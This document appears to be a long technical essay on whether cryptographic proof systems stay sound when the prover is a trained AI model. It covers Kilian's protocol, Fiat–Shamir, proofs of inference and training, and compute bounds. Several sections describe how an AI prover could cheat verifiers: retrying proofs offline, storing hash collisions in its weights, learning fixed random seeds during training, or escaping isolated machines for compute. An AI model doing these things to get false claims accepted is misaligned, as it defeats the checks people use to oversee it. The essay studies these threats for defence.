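The hashes can be shortened from 309 bits to about 160 if the verifier makes the stronger assumption that the hash function is ideal, meaning that it behaves like a table of random values that the prover has to look up one at a time. The collision finder can then read the committed string from the prover's lookups, without rewinding. The gap between the two lengths comes from the proof technique, and no known attack exploits it. Closing much of it would be hard, because that would also improve the best analysis of Schnorr's protocol, which cryptographers have studied for decades.

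Rewinding also assumes that the prover's state can be copied, which is generally impossible if the prover is a quantum computer. It was therefore unclear for almost three decades whether Kilian's protocol was sound against quantum provers under standard assumptions. The 2021 paper by Chiesa and colleagues showed that it was, using a method for repairing the prover's state after each answer. The method needs a hash function with a somewhat stronger property than collision resistance. Such functions exist if quantum computers cannot efficiently solve learning with errors, the problem of recovering a secret from many linear equations whose results are all slightly wrong.

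### What the verifier gains

The GKR protocol from the previous section saves the verifier little work on deep circuits, such as one that applies a scrambling function to its own output a million times. Kilian's protocol treats the entire computation as one string, so the verifier can check the result of a deep circuit with the same few short messages as any other computation of similar length.

The table compares the two protocols. The input has n bits, and the circuit in GKR has S gates and depth D. For Kilian's protocol, T is the time needed to check a solution directly and λ is the security parameter. The bounds follow Chen and colleagues and are for a constant soundness error in GKR. Reducing the error to 2^−σ multiplies the verifier's time and the communication by σ.

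| | GKR (interactive proof) | Kilian (argument) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Results of regular circuits | All NP statements |
| Honest prover's time | poly(S) | poly(T, λ), given the solution |
| Verifier's time | about n + D·polylog(S) | n·poly(λ) |
| Communication | D·polylog(S) | poly(λ) |
| Rounds | D·polylog(S) | 2 |
| Assumption | None | Collision-resistant hash functions exist |
| Cheating provers covered | All | Those that run in polynomial time |

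The first row matters for a model that searches for solutions. Suppose a model has found a timetable for a railway network that satisfies millions of constraints. The claim that such a timetable exists is an NP statement, and the timetable is the solution. With Kilian's protocol, the model can prove the claim using far less communication than sending the timetable would take. As the previous section explained, interactive proofs that short are very unlikely to exist for every problem in NP.

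A single protocol can cover all NP problems. *Universal Arguments and their Applications* (Barak and Goldreich, 2008) adapts Kilian's construction to claims of the form "the program M accepts x, together with some solution, within t steps". The verifier's running time is polynomial in the combined length of M, x and t, with t written in binary, so doubling the time limit makes the claim only one bit longer. The protocol takes a constant number of rounds and needs only ordinary collision resistance, whereas earlier analyses had to assume that collisions are hard to find even for much larger attackers.

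Barak and Goldreich also explain why such a protocol seems to need a limit on the prover. If it were sound against every prover and its messages never exceeded n³ bits, the game-tree search from the previous section could decide every problem in NP with about n³ memory, even those whose solutions are n^100 bits long, which nobody knows how to do.

The honest prover still has to produce the entire PCP even though the verifier reads only a few hundred symbols, and Chiesa and colleagues call the known constructions wildly inefficient. Practical systems replace the PCP with an interactive oracle proof, in which the prover commits to several strings in turn and the verifier sends random numbers in between. These extra rounds greatly reduce the amount of computation the honest prover has to do.

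If an honest prover needs more computing power, a cheating prover could have more too. In Barak and Goldreich's protocol, proving some true claims takes the honest prover more time than the definition allows cheating provers, which they call a strange-looking aspect. They avoid this in their applications by using the protocol only for computations of polynomial length. A model that can spend 2^70 steps on an honest proof could instead spend them looking for a hash collision. Against ideal 32-byte hashes, it would succeed with a probability of only about 2^−116, but the verifier has to choose the hash length with such a prover in mind.

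### Proving that the prover knows a solution

For some claims, proving that a solution exists is not enough. Suppose a hospital has stored its archive on a remote server and kept only the 32-byte root of the archive's hash tree. It asks a model on the server for its patients' average age. The model answers 47 and proves that there is an archive with this root and an average age of 47. This statement is almost certainly true even if the right answer is 52, because very many possible archives share the root. Soundness protects the hospital only against false statements, so it doesn't help here.

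The hospital needs an *argument of knowledge*, which comes with an extractor, an efficient algorithm that can rewind any convincing prover and recover a solution from its answers. The knowledge error is the highest probability that a prover convinces the verifier but the extractor fails. Here, the extractor recovers an archive with the right root and an average age of 47. If this archive differs from the hospital's, the two together reveal a collision, so a prover that cannot find collisions must have used the hospital's.

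Kilian's protocol is an argument of knowledge if anyone who holds a convincing PCP can efficiently compute a solution from it. The extractor rewinds the prover to reconstruct the PCP, as in the soundness proof, and then computes the solution. The knowledge error has the same form as the soundness error, with the PCP's knowledge error in place of s_PCP. The knowledge error is also an upper bound on the soundness error, because a false claim has no solution for the extractor to find.

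"Knowledge" in this technical sense does not imply that a model understands the solution or would state it when asked. The verifier cannot normally rewind the prover, so it does not obtain the solution either. The extractor's purpose is to show that a prover without a solution could not have given those answers.

### Proofs in a single message

Kilian's protocol requires the verifier to be present, because the verifier must choose the positions after receiving the root. A *succinct non-interactive argument*, or SNARG, is one short message from the prover that anyone can check later, usually using public parameters that a trusted party generates in advance. One way to build a SNARG is to let a hash function choose the positions, but the usual security proof treats the function as ideal.

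SNARGs for polynomial-time computations can be built without an ideal hash function. Choudhuri, Jain and Jin built one from learning with errors, a standard assumption about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). With it, the prover can show that a given program produces a given output, but the method does not cover all NP statements.

*A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (Ball and Guan, 2026) gives protocols in which a prover shows that it has set aside N bits of storage. The strength of the guarantee depends on the argument system used. With Kilian's protocol, the protocols need only collision resistance and an assumption from complexity theory, but the honest prover must also store the PCP. The result guarantees only that a cheating prover uses more than N^(1/c) bits, for some constant c. With a SNARG for polynomial-time computations, the guarantee rises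 to almost N bits, but this requires what Ball and Guan call a relatively strong assumption. GKR would avoid a cryptographic assumption for this step, but it works well only for computations of low depth.

Chiesa and colleagues summarize a 2011 result by Gentry and Wichs as showing that no black-box reduction to a falsifiable assumption can prove the security of SNARGs for NP as a whole. An assumption is *falsifiable* if an efficient referee can tell when an attacker has broken it. Collision resistance is falsifiable because the referee only has to hash the attacker's two inputs and compare the outputs. A reduction is *black-box* if it runs the cheating prover without looking at how it works, as the reduction for Kilian's protocol does.

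This result does not apply to polynomial-time computations, because the referee can rerun the computation to see whether the prover's claim was false. The referee generally cannot efficiently tell whether an NP statement is false. SNARGs for NP may still be secure despite the theorem, and several candidates exist. Their security proofs treat a hash function as ideal or rely on an assumption that no efficient referee could test, such as that anyone who produces a certain kind of value must know the input it came from.

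A model that has carried out a specified polynomial-time calculation can therefore prove the result in one message, under a standard assumption. If it has instead solved a hard search problem, such as finding a timetable, the verifier can use Kilian's interactive protocol and assume only collision resistance. A short, single-message proof of that claim requires a stronger assumption.

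## Can one proof combine both kinds of soundness?

Kilian's protocol combines them, since its PCP is sound however much computing power the prover has, and only its hash tree depends on a limit on that power. Most practical proof systems have the same structure, often with sum-check in place of the PCP. They rely on a computational assumption for the commitment, and again if the proof has to be a single message, because a hash function must then supply the questions. The combined system is only an argument, since a prover that can break either step can get a false claim accepted.

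In 2026 researchers published several systems of this kind for AI computations. They are designed to catch cheating by the company or person that trains or runs the model, not by the model itself. If a model answers that 91 is prime, an honest server can give a valid proof that the model produced this answer, even though the answer is wrong (91 is 7 times 13). The soundness errors would add up the same way if the model were the prover.

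### How the errors add up

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, describe a proof for auditing a trained model whose developer wants to keep the weights secret. It has four steps:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts the next word, and the range of scores it will accept.
2. The developer sends a commitment to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts. The developer can no longer adjust the weights to suit them.
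4. The developer runs the model on the texts, commits to the intermediate results, and proves that the committed weights give the claimed score.

The proof works backwards through the model's layers, as GKR does with a circuit. It uses sum-check for the matrix products. Functions such as exponentials are not low-degree polynomials, so the developer uses a lookup, which shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table. This leaves claims about single points of the committed data, and the developer opens the commitments at those points.

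A developer can cheat in three ways, and only the last has a computational bound:

- It can try to pass off a false sum-check. The field has about 2^255 elements, and the longest sum-check has 23 rounds of degree 4. The error is therefore at most 92/2^255, which is below 2^−248.
- It can try to pass off a false lookup. The largest one compares 2^23 values with a table of 2^12 entries, for an error of about 2^−220.
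- It can try to open one commitment in two ways. To do so it would have to solve a discrete logarithm problem, which means working out how many times one must add a known element of a mathematical group to itself to get another given element.

The proof for one model with 1.3 billion parameters contains 1,926 sum-checks and lookups, and their errors add up to less than 2^−209. For the commitments, Liang and colleagues assume an error of 2^−128 for the discrete logarithm problem and another 2^−128 for the procedure that opens them. The total is

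2^−209 + 2^−128 + 2^−128 ≈ 2^−127

The computational terms determine this total almost entirely. Even if the statistical term were 2^70 times larger, the sum would barely change.

Suppose somebody finds a fast way to compute discrete logarithms. The bound of 2^−209 is still correct, because it limits the chance of proving a false claim about data the developer has fixed. But the developer can now change the data after seeing the questions, so the bound no longer protects the auditor. A hash tree fails in the same way if collisions become easy to find.

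An auditor that questions the developer live has some protection against later discoveries, because the developer cannot use a method for breaking commitments that is found only after the questioning. A recorded proof of unknown date offers no such protection, because a forger could have made it after the method was found.

For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, Liang and colleagues estimate that the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds on one graphics processor, plus a one-time commitment to the weights that takes 2 to 3.5 minutes. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. They timed the main operations separately on synthetic data and added up the results.

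### Replacing the verifier's coin tosses with a hash function

Liang and colleagues describe their proof as non-interactive, but they calculate its error for an auditor that generates its own randomness. The usual way to remove the auditor from the exchange is the *Fiat–Shamir transform*, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in 1986. The prover computes each question itself by hashing the claim and all its messages so far. Anyone can later recompute the hashes and check the answers. The method works for protocols such as sum-check, in which the verifier sends only public random numbers.

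The hash has to include the claim. If it leaves out the claimed output of a circuit, for example, the prover can learn the question first and then choose a false output that agrees with the true one at the point being checked.

Even with the claim included, the prover can try again in private. In the earlier sum-check example modulo 101, the prover falsely claimed that the sum was 4. There are 100 false lines that pass the first check and meet the true line at some point. The prover can try only one of them with a live verifier, but with Fiat–Shamir it can compute the hash for all 100 and check whether any hash gives the point where its line meets the true one. If the hash values behave like random numbers, at least one does with probability 1 − (100/101)^100, or about 63%. The second round offers thousands more attempts. An error of 2% per run therefore gives no useful protection without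 interaction, and real systems need much larger fields.

To calculate how much larger, cryptographers treat the hash function as ideal, as in the shorter version of Kilian's protocol. In this *random oracle model*, the only limit on the prover is Q, the number of times it can query the hash function.

Some protocols lose nearly all their soundness even in this model. Suppose a protocol runs a test forty times in sequence, and a cheating prover passes each run with probability 1/2. A live verifier then accepts a false claim with probability 2^−40. With Fiat–Shamir, the prover can vary its first message until the hash gives a question it can answer, which takes about two attempts, and then do the same for each later run. It can therefore get a false claim accepted after about 80 hashes.

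To rule this out, designers use protocols with *round-by-round soundness*, in which a prover with a false claim has at most a small chance ε in each round of reaching a position where it could still convince the verifier, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Each hash query gives the prover one attempt, so with Q queries it succeeds with probability at most about Q·ε.

Some single-message proofs do not need the transform. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) shows how a company can publish the result of a learning algorithm with a certificate that any user can check against a small sample of their own data. If the algorithm is deterministic, the certificate lists the answers to its queries about the data and is statistically sound. If the algorithm is randomized, the company could pick convenient random choices, so a hash function has to make them.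 The certificate is then only computationally sound, in the random oracle model. The loss grows exponentially with the number of stages that need fresh random choices, and the result covers only algorithms with a constant number of stages.

### An error budget for language-model inference

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) applies the transform to a proof that a language model produced a certain text from a certain prompt. The proof is meant to catch a server that runs a cheaper model than it advertises, cuts an answer short, or interferes with the random choice of words. The client checks the proof against a published commitment to the model's weights, and that commitment must come from someone other than the server.

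The prover encodes all its data with an error-correcting code, so that a change in one place affects many others, and commits to the result with hash trees. The verifier checks 153 positions. Solberg's budget lists the chance of escaping detection at each step. These are the main entries:

| Step | Chance of escape per attempt | After counting proof of work |
|---|---|---|
| One round of sum-check or GKR | 2^−119.7 | same |
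| Lookups | 2^−92.9 | 2^−103.9 |
| Combining many encoded strings into one | 2^−163.6 | same |
| Checking 153 positions | 2^−73.4 | 2^−103.4 |

*Proof of work* makes each attempt take more computation. Before the hash function selects the 153 positions, the prover has to find a number whose hash meets a condition that only one number in 2^30 meets. Solberg therefore counts 30 additional bits of security for this step, and 11 for the lookups. These bits are computational because they measure how much computation an attempt takes and don't change its chance of success.

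The largest entry in the last column is 2^−103.4. A prover that makes Q hash queries succeeds with probability of at most

Q·2^−103.4 + O(Q²/2^256)

The second term covers collisions in the hash trees. With 2^60 queries, the bound is about 2^−43, or one in ten trillion. A proof for 4,096 tokens draws about 510,000 random challenges, but their errors do not have to be added up, because each query is an attempt at one challenge and its chance of success is at most the largest entry.

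This calculation requires the hash function BLAKE3 to be collision-resistant for the hash trees and to behave like a random oracle for generating the challenges. If a live verifier drew the challenges itself, only collision resistance would be needed.

The budget also depends on the mathematics being right. Solberg points out that no published theorem covers the exact way Sable combines encoded strings, so the entry of 2^−163.6 relies on combining known results. That entry is 60 bits stronger than the weakest one. Solberg also reports that the proof checker Lean has verified a soundness proof for the protocol of Anthropic's FlashProve, a similar system from the same period.

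Sable takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove a 32-billion-parameter model's processing of 4,096 tokens. The proof is exact, but it applies to an integer-only version of the model. In Solberg's test, this version's most likely next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions.

### Cheaper proofs that exclude fewer kinds of cheating

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reduces the proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a small part of the computation. The server commits to the values of all the model's neurons. The client picks a random neuron in the output layer and recomputes its value from the neurons that feed into it. It then moves to one of those neurons at random and repeats the check until it reaches the input, which it knows. Checking isolated neurons would work less well,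 because the differences between two models show up mostly in late layers.

This test is meant to catch a server that runs a different model from the one it promised. Anchuri and colleagues call the guarantee *other-model soundness*, and its error is again a sum, ε_test + ε_sep. The first term is the chance that the test misses a large difference between the two models' neuron values. The second is the chance that two models give clearly different outputs without a large difference in their neuron values. No theorem or cryptographic assumption limits ε_sep. Anchuri and colleagues estimate it from experiments, and their results on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B suggest that it is small.

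A server could also invent the neuron values instead of taking them from another model. The client notices only if its path crosses an inconsistency, so a forger would try to leave as few as possible. Several natural attempts failed in experiments, including one that constructed the values by gradient descent. But Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that a server running a language model can manipulate the output in subtler ways that the test is very unlikely to detect. They leave soundness against arbitrary forgeries as an open problem. The weaker guarantee may be enough for a client that sends many queries and suspects the server of routinely using a smaller model to save money.

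Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, use random checks to certify a whole training run. The trainer records a short fingerprint of the model before and after each update, along with a hash of the training data. A hash of this record decides whether a checking program replays the update, which happens for 1% of updates in the experiments. Liu and Sharma let the trainer be malicious and control the training code, the data and the computer's memory, but they assume four limits on it:

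- It runs in polynomial time.
- It cannot find hash collisions or forge signatures.
- It gets only one attempt for each random number that the verifier issues, and an aborted run counts as a failure.
- It cannot forge or alter the checking program.

The last assumption takes two forms. The security proof assumes that the checking program comes with a cryptographic proof of its own execution. The faster practical version assumes that the trainer cannot extract or modify the program's obfuscated code, which Liu and Sharma call an engineering assumption.

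Suppose the trainer falsifies only the optimiser state, the data that the training algorithm carries from one update to the next. Replaying a bad update always exposes this, but each update has only a 1% chance of being replayed, so 300 bad updates all go undetected with a probability of about 5%. A trainer that could restart freely would need about 20 runs on average to avoid detection, so the limit on attempts matters.

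The guarantee is weaker for changes to the model's parameters that leave the fingerprint intact. For these changes, a replay compares only one random parameter with its correct value. If the trainer altered a tenth of the parameters, each bad update would escape detection with probability 99.9%, and all 300 would escape with probability about 74%. Liu and Sharma show that such changes cannot be confined to very few parameters, and in their experiments the system detected nearly all data substitutions large enough to poison a model. An attempt to optimise a model against the fingerprint also failed.

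### A false statement with an accepted proof

The random oracle model doesn't account for an attacker building the real hash function into the statement being proved. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) uses this to break a Fiat–Shamir version of GKR in which the prover commits to a secret input w and proves that a circuit gives a certain output on w.

The attackers' circuit outputs two numbers, γ and γ − 1. The false statement is that some input makes both outputs 0, which is impossible because they always differ by 1.

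GKR begins by comparing the real and claimed outputs at a random point. It treats the two outputs as the values of a line at 0 and 1. The real line is γ − X, and the claimed line is 0 everywhere, so they meet only at X = γ. A live verifier would draw γ with a probability of one in the size of the field. With Fiat–Shamir, the point is instead

r = h(digest of the circuit, claimed output, commitment to w)

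where the digest is a short hash of the circuit's description. The attackers design the circuit to compute this same hash and use the result as γ. If the hash is 37, the real outputs are 37 and 36, and the line 37 − X is 0 at exactly the point where the verifier looks. All later claims in the protocol are then true, so the prover can finish honestly, and the verifier accepts with certainty.

To compute r, the circuit needs its own digest, but writing the digest into the circuit would change the digest. The attackers avoid this by supplying the digest as the secret input w.

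Choosing another hash function does not prevent the attack, because attackers can build a circuit that contains any function the verifier can compute, provided that the protocol allows enough depth. A true random oracle would prevent it, since no circuit can contain an unpredictable table of random values. The interactive version of the protocol is sound, and removing the interaction makes the attack possible.

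Khovratovich and colleagues extend the attack to any circuit and any false output. They rewrite the circuit so that it still computes the same function on every input, but the verifier also accepts a proof of the false output. Testing the rewritten circuit would reveal nothing wrong. The circuit's security therefore depends on how it is written as well as what it computes.

Cryptographers had known for years that Fiat–Shamir can fail, but according to Khovratovich and colleagues all earlier examples were protocols designed to fail. The protocol in this attack is standard and used in practice. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls the result exciting in theory but still highly contrived, and predicts no practical attacks. A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering's *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) is harsher, calling ideal models "bogus"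 because they can create confidence in schemes that are totally insecure in practice. How much the attack matters depends largely on who chooses the circuit, because an attacker who can submit any program has what the attack requires, while a server that must use a fixed, published circuit for a known model does not.

Khovratovich and colleagues suggest two kinds of fix. One is to prevent the circuit from computing the hash function, by limiting the circuit's depth or using a hash function that needs more depth. The other is to make the prover commit to intermediate values of the computation, which this version of GKR does not require. The researchers know of no attack on protocols with these changes, but whether the changes are enough is an open question. A verifier that can stay online can avoid the problem by drawing the random numbers itself.

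Both zkLLMPoT and Sable commit to intermediate values, and their circuits for language models don't need to compute a hash function. But Solberg plans to shorten Sable's proofs, which are over 100 megabytes long, by having the prover prove that Sable's verifier accepts them. The verifier spends much of its time computing BLAKE3, the hash function that generates the challenges, so the circuit for this new proof would have to compute BLAKE3 too.

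## What limits a trained model, and how should those limits be counted?

An argument protects a user only if it covers the model giving the proof. Chen and colleagues give the usual reason for assuming that it does, which is that AI models are powerful but computationally bounded. They add that, under computational soundness, a cheating prover's chance of success depends on how long it runs. For a particular model, we therefore need numbers for both the running time and the chance of successful cheating.

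### Why polynomial time does not describe a single model

"Polynomial time" describes how an algorithm's running time grows as its input gets longer. A trained model has a fixed number of weights and a maximum input length, so the number of steps it takes to produce a token never exceeds some constant. A constant is a polynomial, so every such model runs in polynomial time, as does a machine that always takes 2^200 steps.

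At a fixed security parameter λ, the definition can mislead in either direction. A scheme can count as secure even if an attack breaks it in 2^(λ/10) steps, because that is more than polynomial time. At λ = 256, this attack takes about 51 million steps, which a laptop finishes almost at once. An attack that takes λ^20 steps is polynomial and counts as a break, but at λ = 256 it needs 2^160 steps. The definition of "negligible" has the same weakness. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam use the standard one, which only requires the probability to become small eventually. A cheating prover's success probability could be 1 for all security parameters up to a million and 2^−λ after that, and it would still be negligible.

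*Concrete security* uses numbers instead. A protocol meets the standard for a pair (t, ε) if every prover that takes at most t steps gets a false claim accepted with probability at most ε. The earlier estimate for Kilian's protocol, an error of 2^−40 against provers that take 2^60 steps, has this form. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, defines collision resistance in the same way. A collision finder C receives a random key K, which selects one hash function H_K from a family. Its advantage is

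Adv(C) = Pr[C(K) outputs two different inputs X and X′ with H_K(X) = H_K(X′)]

Under this definition, security is a matter of degree. Rogaway regards a hash function as good to the extent that reasonable attackers have only a small advantage, and deliberately leaves "reasonable" and "small" undefined. Anyone who applies the definition to a model has to define both terms.

### Weights as advice

Counting only the steps that a model takes during a protocol leaves out earlier computation, including training. Cryptographers can account for that computation by requiring soundness against *non-uniform* provers, as Pass and Venkitasubramaniam's definition of an argument does. These provers receive an extra string of advice for each input length. The advice's length must be bounded by a polynomial in the input length, but computing it may have taken any amount of work.

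A trained model fits this definition well. The weights are the advice, and t counts only the steps the model takes after the protocol begins. This is an inference from the definition, which does not mention AI.

Pass and Venkitasubramaniam describe a simple argument that shows how much advice can help. The verifier sends a random puzzle and accepts either an ordinary proof of the claim or a solution to the puzzle, so a prover with a false claim has to solve the puzzle. Suppose the puzzle is the one from the first section, with 128-bit strings: given a random y, find the x with f(x) = y, where f rearranges the strings. A prover without advice that tries 2^86 strings succeeds with probability 2^−42.

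A prover with a trillion 8-bit weights has about 2^43 bits of storage, enough for 2^36 strings. Applying f repeatedly to any string eventually leads back to that string, so all the strings lie on cycles. The advice consists of strings spaced about 2^92 steps apart on these cycles. To solve a puzzle y, the prover applies f repeatedly, starting from y, until it reaches a stored string. It then goes back to the previous stored string on the cycle and applies f until it arrives at y. The last string before y is the solution. The search takes about 2^92 steps instead of 2^128, and it works for every y.

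Computing the advice would take about 2^128 steps. A training run that applied f only 2^86 times would visit one string in 2^42, and the weights would hardly help. The non-uniform definition therefore assumes that a model is far better prepared than its training could have made it. For a verifier, this error is on the safe side. The verifier can also easily remedy it by picking f at random from a large family after training, so that the model has no table for it.

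### Collisions that the weights could contain

Hash functions need the same remedy. As explained in the section on Kilian's protocol, for every fixed hash function there is a short program that prints a collision. If the function maps 64 bytes to 32, a collision takes 128 bytes to write down, the same space as 64 16-bit weights.

People usually dismiss this program because nobody knows how to write it. Rogaway argues that, in practice, collision resistance has always meant that nobody knows how. *A footnote on collision-resistance*, a post on the blog A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering, makes the same point about SHA-512.

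The fact that no human knows a collision is less reassuring when the prover is a trained model, because nobody can read off everything that its weights contain. Researchers published collisions for MD5, an older hash function, in 2004, and examples are easy to find on the web, so a model could have memorised one. Nobody has published a collision for SHA-256, so training would have to find one. If a prover has a collision, the proof of soundness no longer applies, but a single collision doesn't necessarily let the prover cheat, since the colliding inputs must also fit somewhere useful in the hash tree.

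The verifier in Kilian's protocol should therefore draw the key after training, and after the model last saves any notes it can still read. The key also has to be long. A 32-bit key allows about four billion functions, and storing one collision for each would take 2^42 bits, about half the capacity of a trillion 8-bit weights.

Work on random oracles with auxiliary input makes this precise. It treats the hash function as ideal but gives the attacker S bits of advice about it. With K possible keys, N possible outputs and T hash queries, the chance of finding a collision is at most about

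S/K + T²/N

up to logarithmic factors. For 2^43 bits of advice, a 128-bit key, a 256-bit output and 2^86 queries, this is 2^−85 + 2^−84, or about 2^−83. The advice adds almost nothing.

Advice is more useful against functions such as SHA-256, which process long inputs block by block. The chance of finding a collision can reach about S·T²/N, which is 2^−41 with the same numbers. But an attack that makes T queries finds collisions about T blocks long, while the inputs in a hash tree are only 64 bytes each.

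Many single-message proofs use one fixed, public hash function. For these, Rogaway offers a different kind of assurance, based on the reduction that turns a cheating prover into a collision finder. Its strongest form is that anyone who has an effective way to attack the protocol also has an effective way to find collisions. This could be a sealed device, a large program or a human brain, and its owner need not understand how it works.

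A trained model would also fit on that list, though Rogaway wrote long before such models existed. Suppose a model regularly got false claims accepted in Kilian's protocol with a fixed hash function. Its developers could rewind it, as in the soundness proof, and extract a collision without interpreting its weights. This would not stop the model from cheating, but it would give people a collision they did not have before.

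### Training compute and attack compute

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning and that many of the models used considerably less. Vladimir Nesov replies that the largest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them, and guesses that an even larger model planned for 2027 will need about 1.5·10^27 operations.

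In powers of two, 10^26 is about 2^86. Finding a collision in an ideal 256-bit hash function takes about 2^128 hash evaluations, which is 3.4 trillion times 10^26. This comparison understates the gap because it counts each hash evaluation as one operation, while a single SHA-256 evaluation takes a few thousand simple operations.

Training compute measures the computation used to produce the weights. An attack on a freshly drawn key can use only the computation available after the key is drawn, which could be much less or much more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. At 10^15 operations per second per H100, these chips would perform about 2^99 operations in a year.

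The table compares several amounts of computation. It counts every operation as a full hash evaluation, and the powers are rounded.

| Computation | Operations | Chance of a collision in an ideal 256-bit hash |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 for an hour | 2^62 | 2^−132 |
| 20 million H100s for a minute | 2^80 | 2^−96 |
| A training run of 10^26 operations | 2^86 | 2^−84 |
| A training run of 1.5·10^27 operations | 2^90 | 2^−76 |
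| 20 million H100s for a year | 2^99 | 2^−58 |

A neural network computes hashes very slowly, so a model searching for collisions would write a program and run it on whatever hardware it could reach. For this reason, t has to include tools as well as every copy of the model. A thousand copies searching separately have a thousand times one copy's chance of finding a collision. If they pool their results, the chance is a million times as high, because the number of pairs that might match grows with the square of the number of hashes.

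These totals are growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and that OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year, roughly in line with the growth of frontier training runs. Later in 2026, Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold.

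If the world's stock kept tripling, a year's use of all of it would reach 2^128 operations in about 18 years. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, sustaining fourfold growth would require more than doubling investment every year, starting from perhaps a trillion dollars. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

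A verifier can offset growth in the prover's computation with a modestly longer hash. Each doubling of that computation requires two more bits, so moving from 256 to 384 bits offsets 64 doublings, or 32 years of fourfold annual growth. The rewinding proof for Kilian's protocol requires 309 bits against provers that take 2^60 steps, and 387 bits (49 bytes) against provers that take 2^99.

All of this assumes that the attacker searches blindly, in which case its skill hardly matters. But a model that discovered a faster attack would make the table useless, a possibility covered in the next section. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms, so training compute is a poor guide to a model's skill.

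### How many attempts does the prover get?

Suppose an interactive proof has a soundness error of 2^−40 and a model uses it a billion times, always with a false claim. The expected number of false acceptances is at most

10^9 · 2^−40 ≈ 0.0009

Each attempt to prove a false claim needs a new run with the verifier, which can count the runs and stop answering. Whether the total risk of a false acceptance is acceptable depends on the scale of use. With an error of 2^−40 per run, a service that received a billion false claims a day could expect to accept one about every three years, compared with one about every three million years at 2^−60.

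The Fiat–Shamir transform lets a model test proofs offline, so it can keep trying until one passes. At an error of 2^−40 per attempt, it needs about 2^40 attempts, or 1.1 trillion. That takes about 13 days on one machine making a million attempts per second, or 18 minutes on a thousand such machines. The verifier receives only the valid proof and has no record of the failures.

To keep the total error at 2^−40 against a prover that makes 2^86 attempts, each attempt may succeed with probability at most 2^−126. This is stricter than the budget in Solberg's Sable, where the weakest step has an error of 2^−103.4. Sable's bound limits the error to about one in 170,000 against 2^86 hash queries and one in ten trillion against 2^60. The security of a "100-bit" proof therefore depends on who might attack it and for how long.

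### What happens when training rewards acceptance

Training with verifier feedback reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, so attempts made during training count too. Suppose the model submits a billion false answers with proofs during training. If the soundness error is 1%, the verifier may accept as many as ten million of them. If the error is 2^−40, the expected number accepted is below 0.001, so training will almost certainly never reward a false proof.

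Offline testing changes these numbers as well. Suppose the model makes ten million false claims during training and can run the verifier a million times before answering each one, for a total of 10^13 attempts. At an error of 2^−40 per attempt, about nine false proofs could earn a reward. The model would learn from them to search until the verifier accepts, which is more useful than any one proof because it also works on new questions.

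The soundness of an argument depends partly on when the developer draws the hash key. If the key stays the same throughout training, the model needs to find a useful collision only once, because training can then store it in the weights for use in every later run. If each run has a fresh key, collisions found under earlier keys don't help.

Interactive proofs are similarly vulnerable when the verifier's coin tosses repeat. Programmers often fix the seed of a random number generator to make experiments repeatable. If a question then gets the same coin tosses every time it appears in training, the model can learn them. In the sum-check example modulo 101, a model that has learned that the verifier will pick 5 can send 59X + 23 and pass with its false sum every time, although the protocol's soundness error is only 2%. These conclusions about training follow from the definitions of soundness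 and don't depend on how a particular model learns.

### Is a tighter bound available?

A model's architecture may give a more precise limit than the number of operations. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. Theorists have shown that one pass through a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ if the precision of the model's internal numbers grows no faster than logarithmically with the input length. These are the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve, using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are 1. Such circuits can multiply and sort, but they can't carry out long chains of dependent steps unless a shallower computation gives the same result.

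The limit applies to a single pass, which produces one token. The model then makes another pass over that token and everything before it, so a model with 100 layers that reasons for 100,000 tokens goes through ten million layers in sequence. With a polynomial number of intermediate tokens, transformers can do any polynomial-time computation. Step-by-step reasoning therefore brings the limit back to polynomial time, which doesn't bound what a single model can do.

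This can happen even without a separate reasoning step, because a proof is usually many tokens long and the model can use the early tokens when it computes the later ones. In the experiment by Amit and colleagues, the model proved far more of its answers when the training conversations included intermediate steps, which is consistent with the theory, though the experiment was not a test of it. An argument that was sound only against shallow circuits might cover a model that replies with one token, but it would not cover one that writes out a proof or runs code.

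A deadline limits the prover's computation more tightly than the architecture does. Suppose the verifier draws a fresh key at the start of a run and rejects any answer that arrives more than a minute later. Even with all 20 million H100s, a prover could perform only about 2^80 operations on that key, compared with 2^99 in a year. The honest prover has to meet the deadline too, which limits the size of the claims it can prove. A deadline doesn't help when the proof is a single message that the model can prepare with no time limit.

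A developer that runs the model on its own machines can get an even tighter count. If the model has one H100 for an hour, t is about 2^62, whatever its weights contain. This count is only as reliable as the isolation of those machines, because a model that reaches other computers can use their operations too.

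## Can AI models break the assumptions that computational soundness needs?

Counting an attacker's operations limits its chance of success only if it uses a known attack. For a blind search for collisions in a 256-bit hash function, the earlier formula, t²/2^256 for t attempts, shows how much adding computers helps. That formula no longer applies if the attacker discovers a weakness in the function, and nobody could have predicted the new formula from the number of processors the attacker has.

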